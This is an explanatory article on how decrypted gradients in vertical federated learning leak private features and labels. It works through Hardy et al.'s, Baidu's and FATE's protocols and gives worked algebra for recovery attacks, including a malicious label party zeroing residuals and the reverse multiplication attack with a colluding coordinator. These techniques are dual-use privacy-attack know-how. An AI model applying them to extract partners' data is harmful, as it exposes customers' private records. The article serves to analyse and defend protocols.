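# Gradient leakage in vertical federated learning: how decrypted gradients reveal features and error signals

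## What do the parties exchange when they train a model together?

Federated learning lets several organisations or devices train one machine-learning model while each keeps its own data. In horizontal federated learning, the participants hold the same kind of record about different people. Google, for instance, trains next-word prediction on the text on many users' phones. In vertical federated learning, the participants hold different facts about the same people. A bank knows its customers' incomes, balances and repayments, and a local shop knows what many of those customers buy. A model trained on both tables, joined by customer, would probably predict loan defaults better than one trained on the bank's data alone. Privacy law and commercial caution usually keep the two firms from combining their data.

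The parties keep their private columns to themselves and send each other intermediate results of the training calculation. Those results depend on the private columns, so many protocols encrypt them. Many of these protocols then decrypt one result, the gradient for the model's weights, because the parties need it to update the model. A party that reads the gradient can often infer the other party's data from it.

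Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) also use a local bank and a local retailer as their example in *Vertical Federated Learning*, and remark that firms from different industries have more reason to cooperate than to compete. The bank is the label party because it holds the labels, the known answers that the model learns to predict. In this example, they record who defaulted and who repaid. The label party usually also computes the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. The retailer is the feature party because it holds only features, the columns that the model predicts from. Most papers call the label party "active" and the feature party "passive". There can be several feature parties, but the most common arrangement in practice has two firms in total.

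It is hard to say how many firms do this today. Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice*, found strong demand from industry but very few deployed systems, and attributed part of the gap to the data. They sampled a large collection of databases drawn from Wikidata, treated each database as a company, and looked at the pairs that might plausibly train together. Only 0.2% of those pairs had records that matched completely, which is what most algorithms assume. Wikidata tables are a rough stand-in for company records containing phone numbers and customer IDs, so the true share among willing business partners may well be higher. Some firms do use these systems, however. WeBank, a Chinese online bank, has built credit-risk models with an invoice agency, and Fu, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *BLINDFL*, reported that many applications at a company running popular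 social apps used their system. Recent large trials in finance are not necessarily vertical. In a 2025 trial that Swift, the interbank messaging network, ran with 13 banks, each bank trained on its own transactions (NVIDIA, *Industry Use Cases*).

Before training, the parties must match their rows. They typically run private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that lets two parties find the customer identifiers they share without revealing the rest to each other. Afterwards, row 17 at the bank and row 17 at the shop describe the same person.

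### One step of logistic regression

Logistic regression is the simplest model trained this way. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products to get a score z, and turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts the weights in small steps, each using a batch of b customers.

Let X₁ be the bank's table for the batch, with one row per customer and one column per feature, and let w₁ be the weights on those columns. X₂ and w₂ are the shop's table and weights. In each step the bank computes partial scores X₁w₁ and the shop computes partial scores X₂w₂, one number per customer. The sum of the two is the full score z. The bank turns z into probabilities p and subtracts the labels y (1 for a default, 0 for a repaid loan). The result is the residual r = p − y, which gives the size and direction of the prediction error for each customer. The gradient is X₁ᵀr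 for the bank's weights and X₂ᵀr for the shop's. Each entry of a gradient corresponds to one feature and is the sum, over all customers in the batch, of the customer's value for that feature times the customer's residual. Both parties then move their weights against the gradient, so the shop replaces w₂ with w₂ − ηX₂ᵀr, where η is the learning rate.

Take a batch of two customers. The first has a full score of 1.0, hence a predicted default probability of 0.731, but repaid, so the residual is 0.731. The second has a score of −0.5 and a probability of 0.378, but defaulted, so the residual is −0.622. If the shop's first feature is the number of purchases last week, 2 for the first customer and 3 for the second, the gradient for that weight is 2 × 0.731 − 3 × 0.622, or about −0.405. With a learning rate of 0.1 the weight rises by 0.04. (Many implementations divide the gradient by the batch size,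 which only rescales the step.)

The shop cannot do this alone because it has the purchase counts but not the residuals, which depend on the bank's labels. If the bank sent the residuals directly, the shop could read every label from the signs, since a residual is positive for a customer who repaid and negative for one who defaulted. The partial scores that the shop sends to the bank reveal less directly, but they still summarize the shop's columns. Fu and colleagues point out that customers with similar features get similar scores, so the bank would learn something about which customers resemble each other.

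### The same step in a split neural network

When the parties train a neural network, they split it in two. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that wants to predict underwriting risk with help from a maker of wearable devices and a health centre. The insurer picks a batch of customers and sends their identifiers to its two partners. Each partner runs its own part of the network, the bottom model, on its own records and sends back the outputs, called activations, which are a short list of numbers per customer with no obvious meaning. The insurer joins the lists, feeds them to the top model to get predictions, and compares the predictions with the labels.

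The insurer then works backwards from the loss, calculating how it would change if each activation changed slightly. These derivatives form the error signals, one row per customer, and the insurer sends each partner the rows for that partner's activations. The partner can use the chain rule to combine them with derivatives it computes locally and obtain the gradient for its own weights. Raw records and labels stay with the parties that hold them.

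In matrix form, suppose that the feature party's part of the network is a single linear layer. It has a table X of b customers by d features and a weight matrix W of d rows and k columns, and it computes Z = XW, which gives k outputs per customer. The error signal D is the derivative of the loss with respect to Z and has b rows and k columns. The weight gradient is

G = XᵀD,

a matrix of d rows and k columns. Logistic regression is the case k = 1, where D is just the column of residuals. When the feature party's network has several layers, the same formula holds at each linear layer, with that layer's input in place of X. One factor of the product comes from the features and the other from the labels, and for that reason someone who knows one of them can often solve for the other.

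In *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning*, Jin, Rachuri and colleagues at Visa Research (2026) describe the same exchange without encryption as a baseline and conclude that it protects neither side. The party running the top model sees every activation, and the feature parties see an error signal for every customer.

### Encryption that can add

A natural fix is to send only encrypted numbers, provided that the receiver can still calculate with them. Additively homomorphic encryption makes this possible to a limited extent. The scheme that most vertical protocols use is Paillier's, from 1999. Whoever sets it up creates a public key, which anyone may use to encrypt, and a private key, which is necessary for decrypting. Write Enc(u) for the encryption of a number u. Without the private key, anyone can do two things:

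- add two encrypted numbers, Enc(u) + Enc(v) = Enc(u + v);
- multiply an encrypted number by a known one, c · Enc(u) = Enc(cu).

These two operations are enough to compute a gradient. If the shop holds Enc(0.731) and Enc(−0.622) and the matching purchase counts are 2 and 3, it can compute 2 · Enc(0.731) + 3 · Enc(−0.622) = Enc(−0.404), the encrypted gradient for that column, without learning either residual. Repeating this for every column gives the encryption of X₂ᵀr.

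The scheme does not allow multiplying two encrypted numbers, which makes it awkward to leave the gradient encrypted. In a network with several layers, the error signals for one layer are the error signals of the layer above multiplied by the weights in between. If the gradient stayed encrypted, those weights would be encrypted from the first update on. The error signals are already encrypted, so the next backward pass would have to multiply two encrypted numbers.

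Logistic regression avoids this problem if the parties replace the curved probability function with a straight line, because every product then includes a known number. But Hardy, Henecka and colleagues (2017) calculated in *Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data via entity resolution* that with a 1,024-bit key, their encoding has room for only about 19 successive multiplications before the numbers overflow. A training step uses about three (by the features in the forward pass, by the features again in the backward pass, and by the learning rate), so encrypted weights would last perhaps six steps, while real training takes thousands. Fully homomorphic schemes can multiply ciphertexts, but they need much more computation than Paillier, which is already slow. Adding two numbers encrypted with Paillier takes a hundred to a thousand times as long as adding two ordinary ones.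 It is far easier to have the party with the private key, called the key holder, decrypt the gradient, so that the weights can be updated unencrypted and the count of multiplications starts again from zero.

### The protocol of Hardy and colleagues

Hardy and colleagues gave the first full account of how to do this for logistic regression, from matching the rows to the finished model. It is a useful example because they specify what each party sees. The three parties are a data provider with features and labels, like the bank, a second provider with only features, like the shop, and a coordinator. The coordinator has no data of its own, creates the keys and keeps the private one.

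The probability function is the first obstacle, since nobody can compute e^(−z) on a ciphertext with additions and known multipliers. The researchers replaced the loss with the start of its Taylor series, the polynomial that best fits a curve near a chosen point. With labels written as y = −1 or +1, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−yz)), and near z = 0 it is approximately

log 2 − yz/2 + z²/8.

The derivative of this with respect to z is z/4 − y/2, which replaces the residual. It is linear in z, so the parties can compute it from encrypted pieces. For the two customers above, it is 0.750 and −0.625, while the exact residuals are 0.731 and −0.622. The approximation is poor further from zero. At a score of 4, for example, the true probability is 0.98, but the linear approximation gives 1.5.

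The approximation deliberately stops at the squared term. The series has no cubic term, so a third-order version would be identical. Fourth- and fifth-order polynomials drop below zero for large scores and have no minimum, and the sixth order takes a lot of computation under encryption. The second-order version seems good enough for prediction, at least when features are rescaled to a common range. On nine standard datasets, its accuracy and its AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, were within 1.8 points of ordinary logistic regression, and mostly within half a point.

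The coordinator also matches the rows. The two firms send it scrambled codes made from details such as names and birth dates. It returns an order for each firm's rows and an encrypted flag m for every row, which is 1 if both firms have that person and 0 if not. The paper calls these flags a "mask", but they are unrelated to the random masks that some later protocols add to a gradient. Neither firm can tell which of its customers the other firm also has.

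Then, for every batch:

1. The coordinator sends the current weights to the bank, unencrypted. These are the weights for both firms' features.
2. The bank picks the rows of the batch. For each row it computes its share of the residual, a quarter of its partial score minus half the label, and multiplies the encrypted flag by this number. It sends the shop the weights and the row numbers in the clear, and the encrypted shares.
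3. The shop multiplies the encrypted flags by a quarter of its own partial scores and adds the results to the bank's shares. It now has the complete residuals, encrypted, with a zero wherever the row has no match. It multiplies them by its features to get its part of the gradient, also encrypted, and sends both to the bank.
4. The bank multiplies the encrypted residuals by its own features to get the other part of the gradient. It forwards the two encrypted parts to the coordinator, but not the residuals.
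5. The coordinator decrypts the gradient, updates the weights, and begins again at step 1.

The coordinator can therefore read the gradient in step 5. With plain gradient descent, both firms can also recover it, because they receive the weights before and after each update. They divide the difference by the learning rate and correct for a known regularisation term. Hardy and colleagues explain this in an appendix. The table gives their account of who can read what. The row for the residuals is an addition that follows from the messages above.

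| | Bank (label party) | Shop (feature party) | Coordinator (key holder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's features and labels | yes | no | no |
| Shop's features | no | yes | no |
| Which rows match | no | no | yes |
| Rows in each batch | yes | yes | no |
| Residuals | encrypted only | encrypted only | never receives them |
| Weights of the whole model | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient of the whole model | yes, from the change in weights | yes, from the change in weights | yes, by decrypting |
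| Loss on held-out rows | no | no | yes |

The system reached about 88.5% accuracy on a credit-scoring dataset of about 160,000 customers split between two simulated firms. This was within 0.1 percentage points of logistic regression on the pooled and perfectly matched data. Encryption made training roughly a hundred times slower.

The researchers did not treat the gradient as private, and that decision affects everything built on this design. They did identify two cases in which the gradient leaks information. If a batch contains no matched customers, the gradient is zero, and both firms learn that they share nobody in it. If it contains exactly one, the gradient is the product of that person's features and residual, so the shop can divide by its own features to find the residual and, from that, the label. Their remedy was to choose the batch size so that the coordinator can check beforehand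 that so few matches are unlikely. They stated that they offered no protection against leaks through the model and its successive updates.

Later protocols assign the key differently. Yu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning*, note that the label party often takes over the coordinator's job, so the firms don't need to find a third party they both trust. Other designs give each firm its own key pair. The arrangement affects who can read each gradient and what that reader already knows.

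### What an adversary may do

Security claims for these protocols depend on how the parties are assumed to behave. A semi-honest party, also called honest-but-curious, follows the protocol but tries to learn whatever it can from the messages it receives. A malicious party departs from the protocol, for example by sending false values. In the scheme above, a malicious bank could pick batches of one customer so that each gradient comes from a single person. Zhao and colleagues study a malicious wearable maker that tampers with its activations during training so that it can later get an ineligible insurance application approved.

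Most of the protocols assume semi-honest parties, which follow the protocol but may analyse the messages they receive. A bank that stores every gradient and spends a week solving equations with them is still semi-honest. Hardy and colleagues justified this assumption by pointing out that both firms want an accurate model, and Jin and colleagues by pointing to the legal and reputational damage of being caught. Both arguments are reasonable for active cheating, but neither gives a firm a reason not to analyse messages it has legitimately received, which nobody else can detect.

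Hardy and colleagues also assume that the parties do not collude. Their design depends heavily on this assumption, because the shop holds the encrypted residuals and the coordinator holds the private key. If the shop gave the residuals to the coordinator, the two together could read every label in the batch.

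## Why does a weight gradient reveal a party's data?

A party that knows the gradient G = XᵀD and one of its factors can try to solve for the other factor on its own, using linear equations. Success depends on how many independent equations the gradient gives per unknown and how precisely the party knows the gradient.

### Where the formula comes from

Take a linear layer and a batch of b examples with d features and k outputs. Write x_ij for feature j of example i, and w_jc for the weight that connects feature j to output c. Output c for example i is

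z_ic = x_i1 w_1c + x_i2 w_2c + … + x_id w_dc.

The error signal δ_ic, the entry of D in row i and column c, is the rate at which the loss changes with z_ic. Now change the weight w_jc slightly. This affects output c of every example and no other output, and it moves z_ic by x_ij times the change in the weight. By the chain rule, the loss therefore changes at the rate

∂L/∂w_jc = x_1j δ_1c + x_2j δ_2c + … + x_bj δ_bc,

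which is the entry of XᵀD in row j and column c. An appendix to *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) contains the same derivation for a single example.

For one example, the gradient is an outer product, a grid that contains every feature multiplied by every error. For a batch of b examples, the gradient is the sum of b such grids, one per example (Bouros and Liavas, 2026, *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*). Whoever decrypts the gradient sees this sum and has to separate the examples' contributions.

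Dividing the gradient by the batch size b doesn't protect the data, since every party knows b. Adding a regularisation term, a multiple of the weights that keeps them small, doesn't protect it either. *Privacy Threats Analysis to Secure Federated Learning* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2021) includes this term in its equations. Each party knows its own weights, so it can subtract the term before solving the equations.

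### A batch of one

Suppose that the batch has one customer, the shop's three features for that customer are x = (2, −1, 3), and the error is 0.4. With a single output, the gradient is

0.4 × (2, −1, 3) = (0.8, −0.4, 1.2).

The shop knows x, so it divides 0.8 by 2 and gets the error, 0.4. The other two entries give the same answer. The bank knows the error, so it divides the whole gradient by 0.4 and gets (2, −1, 3), the customer's complete record at the shop. The shop needs at least one nonzero feature, and the bank needs a nonzero error. Both conditions almost always hold.

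Someone who knew neither factor would learn the proportions between the features but not their size, because 0.2 × (4, −2, 6) gives the same gradient.

### A batch of two

Add a second customer with features (1, 4, 0) and error −0.6. This customer contributes (−0.6, −2.4, 0), and the gradient becomes (0.2, −2.8, 1.2). A single division no longer works, but the shop can write one equation per feature, with r₁ and r₂ for the two errors:

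- 2r₁ + r₂ = 0.2
- −r₁ + 4r₂ = −2.8
- 3r₁ = 1.2

The last equation gives r₁ = 0.4, and the first then gives r₂ = −0.6. These values also satisfy the middle equation, which wasn't needed to find them: −0.4 − 2.4 = −2.8.

The bank is in a weaker position. It knows the errors and wants the shop's features. For the first feature, with unknown values a₁ and a₂ for the two customers, it has only

0.4a₁ − 0.6a₂ = 0.2.

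The true values, 2 and 1, satisfy this, but so do 5 and 3, or 0.5 and 0. The other two entries of the gradient don't help, because they involve other features, which add more unknowns.

The bank can wait, however. Training passes over the same customers many times, and their features stay the same while the errors change with the weights. Suppose that on the next pass the errors are 0.3 and −0.5. The new gradient is (0.1, −2.3, 0.9), and the bank now has a second equation for the first feature:

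0.3a₁ − 0.5a₂ = 0.1.

The two equations have one solution, a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1. The same steps with −2.8 and −2.3 give −1 and 4 for the second feature, and with 1.2 and 0.9 they give 3 and 0 for the third, so the bank now has both records.

In general, the unknowns separate into independent groups of b. The feature party solves for one output's errors at a time, and the label party solves for one feature's values at a time. The table gives the counts, where T is the number of gradients the label party has collected on the same rows.

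| | Feature party | Label party |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | X | D |
| Solves for | the b errors of one output | the b values of one feature |
| Equations from one gradient | d | k |
| Another gradient on the same rows adds | d equations and b new unknowns | k equations and no new unknowns |
| Condition for a single solution | X has rank b, which requires d ≥ b | the D matrices, placed side by side, have rank b, which requires T × k ≥ b |

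The rank is the number of equations left after discarding those that follow from the others, so having enough equations is necessary but not always sufficient.

It isn't always obvious which firm knows which factor. *Parallel Distributed Logistic Regression for Vertical Federated Learning without Third-Party Coordinator* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2019) describes a design in which the bank receives the shop's partial scores unencrypted and computes the residuals itself, so it knows D from the start. In the protocol of Hardy and colleagues, the residuals stay encrypted, but the bank can still solve for them as a feature party would, because it has its own features and knows the gradient for its own weights. Li and colleagues carried out this step in FATE, an open-source framework from WeBank. The bank can then use the residuals as D against the shop's gradient. The shop can do the same to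 the bank. In Hardy and colleagues' protocol, a row without a match contributes a zero, so a shop that solves the equations also learns which of its customers the bank shares, which the encrypted flags are meant to hide.

Zhang and Zhu (2020), in *Additively Homomorphical Encryption based Deep Neural Network for Asymmetrically Collaborative Machine Learning*, reached the same conclusion for neural networks where one party has all the features and the other has only the labels. They warned that decrypting a weight gradient leaks information from both parties at once.

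### How often the feature party has enough equations

If the batch is no larger than the number of features, the feature party's equations almost always have a single solution. *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) proves this for features drawn from a continuous distribution. The equations have more than one solution only if one customer's record is a linear combination of the others', which has probability zero for continuous features. Li and colleagues informally assume that this does not happen, because it is rare in real records.

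Yes/no answers and category codes are not continuous, so two customers can have identical records at the shop. Their errors then always appear in the equations with the same multipliers, and the shop can learn only the sum of those errors.

Batch size is a more serious obstacle because companies' tables are often narrow. *Practical Privacy Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) split three standard datasets between two parties, and no party had more than 20 columns, so a batch of 21 rows would have been too large for any of them. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which studies the horizontal setting, also notes that tabular datasets rarely have more columns than a batch has rows. Collecting more gradients doesn't help the feature party, since each pass adds b new unknown errors.

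Having few columns in a table gives less protection than it appears to. Inside a neural network, X is the input to a layer, and a layer may have hundreds of inputs even if the original table has ten columns. Li et al. and Hu et al. also point out that a party can create more equations by adding columns of random numbers to its table.

Even with too few equations to solve for the residuals, the feature party learns something. In the loan example of the previous section, the shop had one feature, with the values 2 and 3 for two customers, and the gradient was −0.405. This gives it one equation for two residuals, 2r₁ + 3r₂ = −0.405. At least one residual must be negative, and only a customer who defaulted has a negative residual, so the shop knows that at least one of the two defaulted.

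### How long the label party has to wait

With one output, each gradient gives the label party one equation per feature. To recover the features, the label party needs as many gradients as there are rows in the batch. Yang and colleagues likewise conclude that, without a mask on the gradient, the label party learns the features after n rounds on n rows. For a batch of 256 rows, that takes at least 256 passes over the data.

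The label party still needs b passes if the customers are shuffled into new batches for every pass, because each feature has N unknown values for N customers and each pass supplies N/b equations. However, it then has to solve for all the customers at once.

Each gradient gives k equations per feature, so more outputs can shorten the wait, but only if they add independent equations. *Low-Rank Learning by Design* (2024) notes that the gradient's rank is at most the smaller of the ranks of X and D. In a network without nonlinear activations, the rank of D also cannot exceed the width of any later layer. For example, if the shop's layer produces 64 activations and the bank's top model adds them up with weights to get one score, every column of D is a multiple of the same list of residuals, so the 64 equations amount to one. Nonlinear functions such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero,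 break this pattern and can raise the rank. If the layer feeds directly into a softmax, which turns k scores into probabilities adding up to 1, the errors in each row add up to zero, so k outputs give at most k − 1 independent equations.

The straight-line approximation to logistic regression also limits how many independent equations the bank can collect. The residual becomes z/4 − y/2, where z is a weighted sum of the columns of both tables. On a fixed batch, every list of residuals the bank sees is therefore a combination of those columns and the label column. The credit dataset that Weng and colleagues used has 23 features in total, so at most 24 of these lists can be independent. If the batch has more than 24 rows, the bank cannot solve for the features this way, no matter how many rounds of training it observes. Reshuffling can remove this limit because the equations then cover different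 groups of customers. The limit isn't strict with the exact logistic function, but the curve is nearly straight for moderate scores, so later equations add very little.

The published attacks on features usually collect enough equations sooner by also using the shop's partial scores. The unknowns are then the d features of a single customer, and the weight changes supply the coefficients. Weng and colleagues found that after 100 passes this system had full rank on the credit data and on a set of vehicle silhouettes with batches smaller than 500, but not on a breast-cancer dataset. They attributed the exception to the dataset's small number of records for its many features. The number of equations alone would not have been enough to predict this.

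### Small errors in the gradient

So far the gradients have been exact. Suppose now that the first entry of the second gradient reaches the bank as 0.11 instead of 0.1. The equations for the first feature become

- 0.4a₁ − 0.6a₂ = 0.2
- 0.3a₁ − 0.5a₂ = 0.11

and the solution is a₁ = 1.7 and a₂ = 0.8, where the true values are 2 and 1. A change of 0.01 in the gradient has moved the answers by 0.3 and 0.2.

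This happens because the two equations are almost the same. Each describes a line in the plane of possible pairs (a₁, a₂), and the lines have slopes of about 0.67 and 0.6. Because the lines are nearly parallel, a small shift in either one moves their crossing point a long way, which makes the system ill-conditioned. The wrong answer still satisfies the first equation exactly and gets the difference between the two customers nearly right, at 0.9 instead of 1, so the bank knows one combination of the values well and the other badly.

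If the second pair of errors had been 0.5 and 0.4, the lines would have crossed at a wide angle, and the same slip of 0.01 would have changed the answers by only about 0.013 and 0.009. The shop's equations are also well-conditioned, because the two customers' records are very different. If the shop received 0.21 instead of 0.2 in the first gradient and found the best fit to its three equations, neither recovered error would change by more than 0.002.

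The usual measure is the condition number, the ratio of the most to the least that a matrix stretches any vector. For the errors (0.4, −0.6) and (0.3, −0.5), these two factors are about 0.93 and 0.02, so the condition number is about 43. A relative error in the gradients can grow by up to this factor in the solution.

The label party is more likely to face this problem, since it depends on the errors changing from one pass to the next. If the learning rate is small or the model has nearly finished training, the weights and errors hardly change between passes, so the bank collects many nearly identical equations. It does better if it combines gradients from distant stages of training.

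Conditioning matters only if the gradient contains some error to amplify. Paillier encryption works on whole numbers, so protocols must scale and round values first. With a 64-bit encoding, which Hu and colleagues consider enough for good model performance, the rounding error is tiny even after being multiplied by 43. In tests on batches of 2 to 76 rows, Li and colleagues obtained feature values with an average error of at most 0.3% of the average value, although they gave the attacker some of the values in advance when the victim had more than two features. Deliberately added noise is far larger than rounding error, and an ill-conditioned system turns a modest amount of it into large errors.

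Solving large systems of equations takes care even without noise, because computers store numbers with limited precision. *DAGER* (2024), an attack on language models that uses the same gradient formula, has to separate the directions in the gradient that come from the data from those that come from rounding. In exact arithmetic, a batch of b words produces at most b directions, but rounding adds weak extra ones, so the attack discards every direction whose strength falls below a threshold. A label party with nearly parallel equations could do the same, recovering some combinations of the features reliably and giving up on the others.

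### When the attacker knows neither factor

In horizontal federated learning, each client has the features and labels for its own people and sends its gradient to a server. The server knows neither the features X nor the error signals D. If a layer had no bias, the server could learn only the proportions of x from a single example's gradient. Most layers do have a bias, a constant added to each output, which lets the server learn more.

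The bias behaves like the weight of a feature that always equals 1, so its gradient for one example is the error itself. In the one-customer case, the weight gradient is (0.8, −0.4, 1.2) and the bias gradient is 0.4. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the customer's features, (2, −1, 3). *SSGD* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents this division for a single neuron and credits it to earlier work by Phong and colleagues. The paper also argues that later training rounds add no information, because the gradient and the example already determine each other. This holds for one example but not for a batch, as the bank's second gradient showed.

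With two customers, the bias gradient is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the division gives

(0.2, −2.8, 1.2) / (−0.2) = (−1, 14, −6).

The result is −2 times the first record plus 3 times the second, so it resembles neither. *ARES* (2026) calls it a weighted average of the inputs, and Bouros and Liavas show that the weights always add up to 1. Some weights can be negative, so the result may fall far outside the range of the real data. If the second error were −0.39, the bias gradient would be 0.01, the weights would be 40 and −39, and any rounding error would also grow. Bouros and Liavas therefore ignore outputs whose bias gradient is almost zero and rely less on those where it is small.

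To separate the examples in a batch, the server has to find the right factors of G among infinitely many, because the product of XᵀQ and Q⁻¹D is also G for any invertible b × b matrix Q. *SPEAR* (2024) finds the right ones by using the fact that ReLU sets about half of the errors to zero at the start of training, a pattern that wrong choices of Q almost never reproduce. It recovered batches of up to about 25 images exactly, and its successor *SPEAR++* (2025) handled larger batches. Diana and colleagues put the limit of this approach at about 200 examples.

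A party in vertical federated learning can skip this search because it already knows X or D. If the feature party's layer has its own bias and the bias gradient is also decrypted, the party gets another equation, the sum of the errors. In the loan example, this would be enough to solve for both residuals. The bias gradient is 0.731 − 0.622 = 0.109, so the shop knows that r₁ + r₂ = 0.109 as well as 2r₁ + 3r₂ = −0.405. The signs of the residuals show that the first customer repaid and the second defaulted.

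## How can the label party recover the other party's features?

In the 2019 protocol for logistic regression by Yang and colleagues at Baidu, the bank holds the private key, reads the shop's partial scores unencrypted and computes the residuals itself. It encrypts the residuals and sends them to the shop. The shop multiplies them by its features to get its encrypted gradient, adds a random mask to each entry, and returns the result. The bank therefore decrypts only the masked gradient, and the shop subtracts the mask afterwards.

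Yang and colleagues added the mask because the bank could otherwise learn the shop's features after n rounds on n rows.

### Does it take n rounds?

Baidu's protocol keeps the exact logistic curve, so the claim holds for it in exact arithmetic, as long as every round covers the same rows. But one of Baidu's two test datasets has 70,000 rows, so a bank that processed the whole table in every round would need 70,000 rounds. Yang and colleagues also report that the model settles quickly, and after that new rounds add almost nothing.

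Some protocols replace the sigmoid with a linear approximation, which makes the residual z/4 − y/2. On a fixed batch, these protocols can produce at most d + 1 linearly independent residual vectors, where d is the total number of features across both parties. The n-round claim therefore fails for them when a batch has more than d + 1 rows.

A bank that only counted equations would give up at this point. However, the shop's own columns are among those that make up the residuals, and the bank can use this. Suppose that three customers bought 2, 1 and 3 items, that only the second defaulted, and that the bank has no features of its own. The weight starts at zero, so the residuals are (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) and the gradient is 1 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. With a learning rate of 0.2, the weight becomes −0.4, the residuals become (0.3, −0.6, 0.2), and the next gradient is 0.6. The bank has two equations for the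 three purchase counts:

- 0.5a₁ − 0.5a₂ + 0.5a₃ = 2
- 0.3a₁ − 0.6a₂ + 0.2a₃ = 0.6

Many answers fit, such as 6, 2 and 0, and no later round adds a third independent equation. But the residuals changed by (−0.2, −0.1, −0.3) between the two rounds only because the weight on the purchase counts changed, so the counts must be in the proportion 2 : 1 : 3. The only counts in that proportion that satisfy the equations are 2, 1 and 3.

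The same reasoning works for larger tables. The bank can look for solutions that are combinations of the residual lists it has seen. Once it has seen d + 1 independent lists, only one such solution remains for each of the shop's columns. This solution is also the shortest vector that fits the equations, which standard least-squares software usually returns when there are too few equations to determine a unique answer. For the credit data, 24 independent lists would be enough for a batch of any size, so the limit on the rank doesn't protect the shop. Rounding gives it some protection, because successive residual lists are nearly parallel and the bank would recover some combinations of the features much better than others.

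### One residual at a time

A malicious bank can avoid most of this algebra. Yang and colleagues point out that the label party can set every residual except one to zero, so that the gradient contains only one customer's contribution. If the bank encrypts the residuals (0, 0, 1) in the example above, the gradient is 3, the third customer's purchase count. If the shop had fifty columns, the gradient would be that customer's entire row. Each further round reveals another row, and rounding errors don't grow because there is no system of equations to solve.

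The shop can't tell from the ciphertexts that the bank has sent zeros for every customer but one, because Paillier encryption adds fresh randomness every time and an encrypted zero looks like any other encrypted number. The bank can also keep training the model during the attack by sending the chosen customer's true residual instead of 1 and dividing the gradient by it to recover the features. Training is then slow and noisy, because the model learns from one customer at a time, but it works. The shop might notice that its gradient is a multiple of one of its own rows, but only if it checks and the bank returns the number it actually decrypted.

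Yang and colleagues describe this as a weakness of their full protocol, but the mask should limit it. If the shop draws a new mask for every round, the bank decrypts only the sum of the customer's row and random numbers. The bank can still see how the shop's partial scores change in the next round. Each customer's partial score changes in proportion to the dot product of that customer's record and the chosen customer's, so the bank learns how similar the two records are.

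### Reading the features from changes in the scores

Partial scores are much more useful to a bank that also knows the gradient. In the example, the shop's partial scores start at (0, 0, 0) and become (−0.8, −0.4, −1.2) after the first update. The bank knows the gradient, 2, and the learning rate, 0.2, so it knows the weight changed by −0.4. It divides the new scores by −0.4 and gets the shop's feature values, 2, 1 and 3, after a single update.

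When the shop has several features, the changes satisfy

X₂(w₂′ − w₂) = −ηX₂g,

where w₂ and w₂′ are the weights before and after an update and g is the gradient. The left side is the change in the partial scores, which the bank reads off, and the only unknown is X₂. The bank can solve for each customer separately, so it needs as many independent weight changes as the shop has columns, however many rows the batch has. If the shop has ten columns and the batch has 256 rows, ten weight changes take the place of 256 gradients.

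Weng and colleagues (2020) call this the reverse multiplication attack and tested it on FATE's default logistic regression. There, the parties encrypt their partial scores with the coordinator's key, and the coordinator returns each party's gradient only to that party, so the bank needs the coordinator's help. The bank stores the shop's encrypted partial scores for every batch, gets the private key and the shop's gradients from the coordinator, and decrypts the scores. It then solves for the shop's features using the equations from successive passes over the same batch. Nobody sends a false message, so the model trains normally.

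Collusion with the coordinator is a strong assumption, and Hardy and colleagues explicitly rule it out. Weng and colleagues defend it, arguing that one of the participants usually runs the coordinator for convenience, such as a bank in a partnership with an online retailer, and that an independent coordinator would have a financial incentive to sell its help. They add that running the coordinator inside protected hardware, such as Intel's SGX, doesn't fully solve the problem because researchers have broken SGX with side-channel attacks. If the bank runs the coordinator, the attack only requires it to combine two sets of records it already has.

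The experiments split each dataset between a bank-like party with the labels and a shop-like party without them, used 80% of the rows for training, and measured the rank of the equations after 100 passes.

| Dataset | Rows | Attacker's features | Victim's features | Enough independent equations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit (card customers) | 30,000 | 13 | 10 | yes, with batches under 500 |
| Vehicle (silhouettes) | 946 | 9 | 9 | yes, with batches under 500 |
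| Breast (tumour measurements) | 699 | 10 | 20 | no |

(The paper gives 699 rows for Breast, but its counts of benign and malignant cases add up to 569.)

Weng and colleagues conclude from the rank that the attacker can steal all of the victim's data on Credit and Vehicle, but they don't report how close the recovered values are to the true ones. A full-rank system can still be ill-conditioned. Smaller batches gave higher ranks, probably because the model makes more updates between two passes over the same rows and those updates point in more varied directions.

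Weng and colleagues attribute the attack's failure on Breast to a shortage of records, but redundant features may also have contributed. Many of the dataset's features measure nearly the same thing, such as the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei. Their gradients therefore rise and fall together, and 100 passes may move the weights in far fewer than 20 clearly different directions. If this explains the failure, the attacker would still recover some combinations of the features, and a larger dataset with equally redundant columns would also resist the attack.

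They contradict themselves on the learning rate, writing first that smaller learning rates tend to raise the rank, and then that the rank is full on Credit and Vehicle when the learning rate is above 0.02. The second statement is easier to explain, because a tiny learning rate produces nearly identical equations. A very large learning rate could also weaken the attack if the model converged after a few passes. Neither statement is a reliable basis for a firm's choice of learning rate.

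FATE still offers this design. Its *logistic regression* page describes a coordinator that computes the gradient, sends each party its share and can obtain the complete model weights. FATE also has a version without a coordinator, which combines secret sharing with homomorphic encryption. The *Federated Linear Regression* page warns that the coordinator version is less secure and advises users to choose the other one where possible.

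In the original protocol of Hardy and colleagues, the bank may not need a colluding coordinator. It receives the weights for both firms' features in every round. If the batch has no more rows than the bank has columns, the bank can also solve its own gradient for the residuals, then remove its own scores and labels to get the shop's partial scores for the matched customers. The attack needs only these weights and partial scores. With 13 columns, as in the credit experiment, this works only for batches of up to 13 rows.

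### What the scores reveal without the gradient

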